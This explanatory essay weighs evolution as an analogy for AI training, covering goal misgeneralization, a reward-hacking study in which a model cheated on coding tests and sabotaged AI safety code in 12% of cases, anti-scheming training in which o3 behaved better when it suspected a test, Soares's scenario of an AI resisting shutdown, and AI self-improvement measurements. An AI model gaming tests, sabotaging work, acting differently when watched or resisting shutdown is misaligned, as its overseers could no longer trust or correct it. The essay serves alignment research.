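Researchers no longer need evolution for an example of a trained system that pursues an unintended goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program often ran past it to the end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. This is a real case of the problem in the red-door example. Putting the coin in a random place in as few as 2% of the training levels made the program much less likely to ignore it.

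In the same year, Shah, Varma and colleagues described another case in *Goal Misgeneralization*. A program had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it kept following, even though it could observe the penalty it received each time.

These programs were small, and nobody showed that they planned ahead or had anything like desires. But they show that gradient descent can produce skilled behaviour aimed at a proxy even when the reward is correct. The 2% result is just as relevant, because it shows that a little extra data can remove a proxy once someone has thought of it.

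Later studies of language models found that when a model learns to cheat on its training tasks, it can also start to misbehave in ways that the training never rewarded, which the evolution analogy did not predict. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the test program early with a code that counts as success. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where these cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point its other behaviour became worse. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

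The cheating is an outer failure, since the tests rewarded it. The spread to sabotage is harder to explain by proxies, because sabotage was not associated with high scores in training. The most likely explanation is that human-written text links cheating with other bad behaviour, so a model that learns to cheat also becomes more like a character who would do the rest. An additional test supports this. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated as often as before, but the other bad behaviour fell by 75–90%.

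A squirrel's instincts do not change when someone describes nut-hoarding to it differently, so this result counts against using evolution as a detailed guide to what models will learn. The result is not reassuring overall, because a flaw in one kind of reward had wide effects that nobody intended. But the remedy took little effort, and the researchers found it by studying models.

In other experiments, training gave models the trait that researchers intended. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues taught OpenAI's model o3 to consult written rules against secretly withholding or distorting information (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, 2025). In a wide range of tests unlike the training, the rate of covert behaviour fell from 13% to 0.4%. Tice, Radmard and colleagues added text about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion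 weights (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026). The models' rate of misaligned choices in test scenarios fell from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the effect but did not remove it.

In the first of these successes, the OpenAI model's reasoning often included statements that it was probably in a test, and Schoen and colleagues found that it behaved better when it did. Part of the improvement may therefore be limited to tests, which is the possibility that the pessimist in the dialogue worries about. The second study used much smaller models than companies now sell, and it measured their choices in described situations, not their actions in real ones.

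### A possible failure and a nearly certain one

People use the evolution argument to support the conclusion that training a model on a measure does not guarantee that the model will pursue what its makers intended. They also use it to support a much stronger conclusion, that a very capable model will almost surely pursue something else, with disastrous results. Soares asks people to keep such claims apart. He hopes nobody will dispute that people don't maximise fitness, and regards the step from there to a disastrous future as more controversial.

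| Premise | Does the weak conclusion need it? | Does the strong conclusion need it? |
|---|---|---|
| A search that rewards results can produce a system that pursues a proxy | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient descent can do this too | Yes | Yes |
| It will do so in nearly every case, whatever data and rewards engineers choose | No | Yes |
| Engineers will not find and correct the proxy in time | No | Yes |
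| The gap between the proxy and the intended goal will grow as the model becomes more capable | No | Yes |
| A model that cares only partly about what people value will leave them badly off | No | Yes |

The weak conclusion, that training for one objective can produce a system that pursues another, is secure. Since 2022 it has not depended on evidence from evolution, because the CoinRun experiment showed the same gap in a network trained by gradient descent. The human case adds that the gap can persist in a creature intelligent enough to understand the process that made it, since people who learn about genetic fitness do not start to pursue it.

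Soares argues that the gap grows because small differences between two goals become large when something pursues either of them to an extreme. Choosing the sweetest food and choosing the most nourishing one lead to similar meals when the options are apples, berries and roots, but to very different meals when the options include everything a factory can make. This is a good reason to expect the gap to widen if a model has a fixed proxy, many new options and no one to correct it. The argument is less persuasive if the model has several aims that limit one another, or if its makers keep training it as its options increase.

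Evolution offers almost no evidence about how often proxies arise or whether engineers will catch them. Humans are one species produced by one unsupervised process, and a single failure can't show how often a supervised process fails. Breeders have had mixed results, and so have experiments on language models. Better evidence would come from training a series of increasingly capable models to have the same trait, then testing for it in situations the models can't distinguish from ordinary use.

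## Does the sudden rise of human capability predict a similar jump in AI?

Over the last hundred thousand years, people went from stone tools to spacecraft while their brains changed little. Natural selection had produced brains that could learn, and human capability then grew far faster through learning than it could have through selection. If training corresponds to evolution, a trained model might likewise start to improve much faster than training improves it. The human case is weak evidence for this, because culture probably caused much of the human jump by reducing how much knowledge was lost between generations, and training mostly lacks that obstacle. AI progress could still speed up in other ways, especially if AI systems help to develop their successors.

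### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted that AI would at some point take a "sharp left turn". He meant that a system's abilities would suddenly extend to fields far from its training, such as physics and bioengineering, but its good behaviour would not. He pointed out that humans reached the Moon without many generations of selection against bad rocket engineers. With machines, humans also far surpassed every other animal in airspeed, altitude and carrying capacity.

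He imagines a company that trains an AI in games and simulations. The AI learns to avoid unnecessary damage, answer moral questions correctly, and let its operators remove it from a game, so the company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities spread to new fields, and it starts to resist shutdown, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if it keeps running.

Soares expects abilities to generalise further than good behaviour because a system can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks. A system with false beliefs makes wrong predictions, which training or experience can correct. Nothing corrects its goals in the same way, since accurate beliefs are useful for almost any goal. Humans, for example, came to understand genetic fitness without adopting it as their goal.

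His argument doesn't require an AI that redesigns itself. As he notes, humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

### Learning that dies with the learner

Pope replied in 2023 that a peculiarity of evolution explains the human jump. His argument runs as follows:

1. Brains learn much faster than genomes change. At two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection adjusts the population's genes once.
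2. In other species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, so each generation starts again from almost nothing.
3. Human culture passes on part of this learning. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, that is about 100,000 updates per generation, compared with selection's one.
4. Progress therefore became enormously faster once culture could accumulate, without any sudden improvement in individual brains.
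5. Training already keeps what it has learned from one step to the next, and engineers reuse data and methods for the next model. AI therefore has no comparable obstacle to remove.

The factor of 100,000 is very rough, because one update in a brain and one round of selection don't produce equal amounts of progress. But a simple calculation shows how much depends on the share of learning that each generation passes on. Suppose each generation discovers 100 useful things, and its children learn a fixed share of everything it knows.

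| Share of knowledge passed on | Useful things known after 1,000 generations |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 50% | 200 |
| 90% | 1,000 |
| 99% | about 10,000 |
| All | 100,000 |

Individuals discover things equally fast in every row. If each generation passes on a share r of its knowledge, the total levels off at 100/(1 − r), so raising r from 90% to 99% multiplies that level by ten. A gradual improvement in language or teaching could therefore produce what later looks like a leap.

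A training run resembles the case in the last row, because each update starts from the weights that the previous one left. Companies do train many new models from random weights, but a new leading model usually takes much more computation than the one before. If each takes ten times as much, all the earlier models together took only about 11% as much as the newest, so even perfect reuse of their training would save little computation.

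AI models also lose some learning, because what they work out in one conversation doesn't change their weights. This loss has become more important as models reason at greater length about single problems. It is still much smaller than the loss in animals, because every conversation starts with all the knowledge from training, and reinforcement learning can train successful reasoning into the weights. Letting models keep what they learn from conversations might speed up progress noticeably, but there is no evidence that the gain would be near 100,000-fold.

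### What else progress needs

We can't be certain that culture made the difference by letting more learning survive. Young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching older ones, so some learning passed between generations long before humans existed. If passing on more learning would have been so valuable, it is surprising that the ability took so long to evolve. Perhaps fire, language or larger cooperating groups first made knowledge more valuable. Language can fit Pope's explanation, because it conveys why a technique works as well as how to copy it. But if we don't know what started human culture, we can't be sure that AI has no counterpart to it.

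Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), agrees with Pope that evolution is too different from AI training to predict the details of AI training. But he thinks Pope explains only how ideas spread. Progress also requires people to pick out the good ideas and keep building on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, despite receiving no new data. They can judge which ideas make sense, and this judgement improves with practice.

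AI systems can improve at chess and formal proofs by practising alone, because software can check every result. No program can reliably check a military strategy or a business plan. Byrnes wrote in early 2025 that publicly available models could not yet select and accumulate ideas to any significant degree. A later system that could do so in every field might go far beyond human knowledge, even though AI never had trouble passing knowledge on.

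Pope had described a similar process, in which a model produces many outputs, scores them and trains on the best. He expects it to stall in most fields, because the scores eventually stop tracking real quality. Whether it stalls depends on how far a model's judgement can improve without an outside check, which researchers can test one field at a time.

### Is the human jump evidence at all?

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, rejects Pope's conclusion. He argues that a sharp left turn in AI would seem less likely if humans had gained their abilities slowly over millions of years and consciously pursued genetic fitness, so what actually happened should make one seem more likely.

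Pope answered in the comments on Mowshowitz's essay that this depends on how likely the human jump was in any case. Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that powerful learning processes generally produce such jumps, and that this tendency would have made the human one certain. If the human jump had only a 10% chance without the tendency, seeing it raises our estimate to

0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 81%

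But if culture would have caused the jump anyway, the 10% becomes 100% and our estimate stays at 30%. Pope thinks this is the case and regards Mowshowitz's alternative history as almost impossible. Mowshowitz doubted that the jump was so inevitable, but conceded that if it was, people should discuss what made it inevitable instead of citing evolution.

Pope's explanation is plausible but not certain, so the right estimate probably lies between these two figures. For example, if the jump had a 60% chance of happening without any general tendency, the estimate would rise from 30% to about 42%.

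Pope and Mowshowitz also disagree about whether AI could develop something like culture. Pope accepts that progress could become very fast if AI systems did AI research or gathered their own training data. Mowshowitz thinks both closely resemble people working out how to teach other people. He expects AI to advance far beyond human level within years once it can do such research, whereas the information age lasted decades and the industrial age centuries. Pope sees little similarity for research and a moderate amount for data. He also doubts that either would suddenly release a learner many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it, as culture did.

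### Would good behaviour keep up?

Pope distinguished fast progress from a sharp left turn, in which good behaviour also breaks down. He listed eight methods for shaping or checking a model's behaviour and eleven recent advances in capability, such as better optimisers, and expected none of the advances to ruin any of the methods. He suggested testing this by pairing a random method with a random advance. Mowshowitz objected that all these methods had worked on systems of roughly similar ability, while the worry is about much more capable ones. The test would be useful, but it can't address that objection until such systems exist.

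Some also argue that good behaviour should spread further than ability. As Byrnes explains it, a person can oppose making a new plague without knowing how to make one, so a preference can cover actions that are still out of reach. This is reassuring if the model really has the preference. Byrnes still worries about systems that learn on their own for long periods, because they would keep discovering options that nobody had tested. Close supervision would help only if engineers could keep up with those discoveries.

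### When AI helps to build AI

Developers have begun to measure how much AI contributes to its own development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several of these measurements, including some from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). According to DeepLearning.AI's *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), Anthropic also reported in that publication that Claude wrote 80% of the company's code.

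| Measurement | Result | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times as many in mid-2026 as in 2024 | More code, which may not mean equally more progress |
| Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity | About 4 times higher with Claude | How much faster people feel, which may exceed the real gain |
| Research decisions by Claude compared with those of researchers | Claude's were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025 | Better judgement, at least in the cases tested |
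| Share of OpenAI's research computing used for internal coding by AI | Up 100-fold in six months | Much heavier use, but not how much it helps |

None of these measures the pace of AI progress itself. Anthropic came closer in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. It judged that the model was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, and had not crossed the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration due to AI. This is evidence that a jump had not already happened at Anthropic, although the company was assessing its own model.

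Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more researchers or computer chips. Better training methods produce a more capable AI, which helps to find still better methods. Progress accelerates by itself if each improvement leads to a larger one.

They estimate from past growth rates that 1% more research effort eventually makes training methods about 1% more efficient. This efficiency gain raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, by about 0.065 points. If each point makes research about 15% more productive, 0.065 points make it about 1% more productive (0.065 × 15), and the loop breaks even.

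The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. If we accept the staff's estimate of a fourfold gain since then, the gain per point is

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%

At that rate, a 1% improvement leads to a further improvement of only about 0.6%, and later gains shrink toward zero. Reaching 15% per point would have required productivity to rise more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think that even a fourfold rise is very likely an overestimate.

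However, 9% is an average over the whole period. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last 8 points, the average would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising, so their calculation is a better guide to the past than to the next few years. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of them call the estimates very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

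An acceleration could also be brief or narrow. Software that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can only double in speed, however good the AI that improves it. A shortage of data or of chips for experiments could slow research. AI systems might become much better at optimising code without becoming equally good at work where results are harder to check.

These measurements can show whether AI progress is speeding up, but not which side is right about the sharp left turn, because Pope allows for fast progress through AI research and Soares's argument doesn't depend on it. To test whether good behaviour fails to keep up with ability, researchers would have to compare a system's behaviour before and after a large gain in ability.

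### Evolution as a guide to the cost of AI

Some forecasters have also used evolution to estimate how much computation AI will need. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors estimated when AI might have effects comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution. For one estimate, she assumed that such an AI would have about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, roughly 750 million, and calculated that training it would take about 10³³ arithmetic operations. For another, she added up the computation in animals' nervous systems over all of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations, as a rough upper limit. She gave each estimate only about 10% of the weight in her forecast.

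In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky objected that evolution and engineers use computation so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much engineers will need from how much evolution needed. A better training method can also greatly reduce the computation required, and we can't predict when someone will find one by counting neurons or genes.

Later models give this objection some support. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has about 530 times as many weights as the genome has bytes, though those weights also store what a person would learn during life. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or about one 200-trillionth of the estimate for evolution. Models at this scale can already write software and solve difficult mathematics problems. This doesn't show that Cotra's upper limit is wrong, but the limit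 is so far above the computation these models used that it is little help in predicting when a particular ability will appear.
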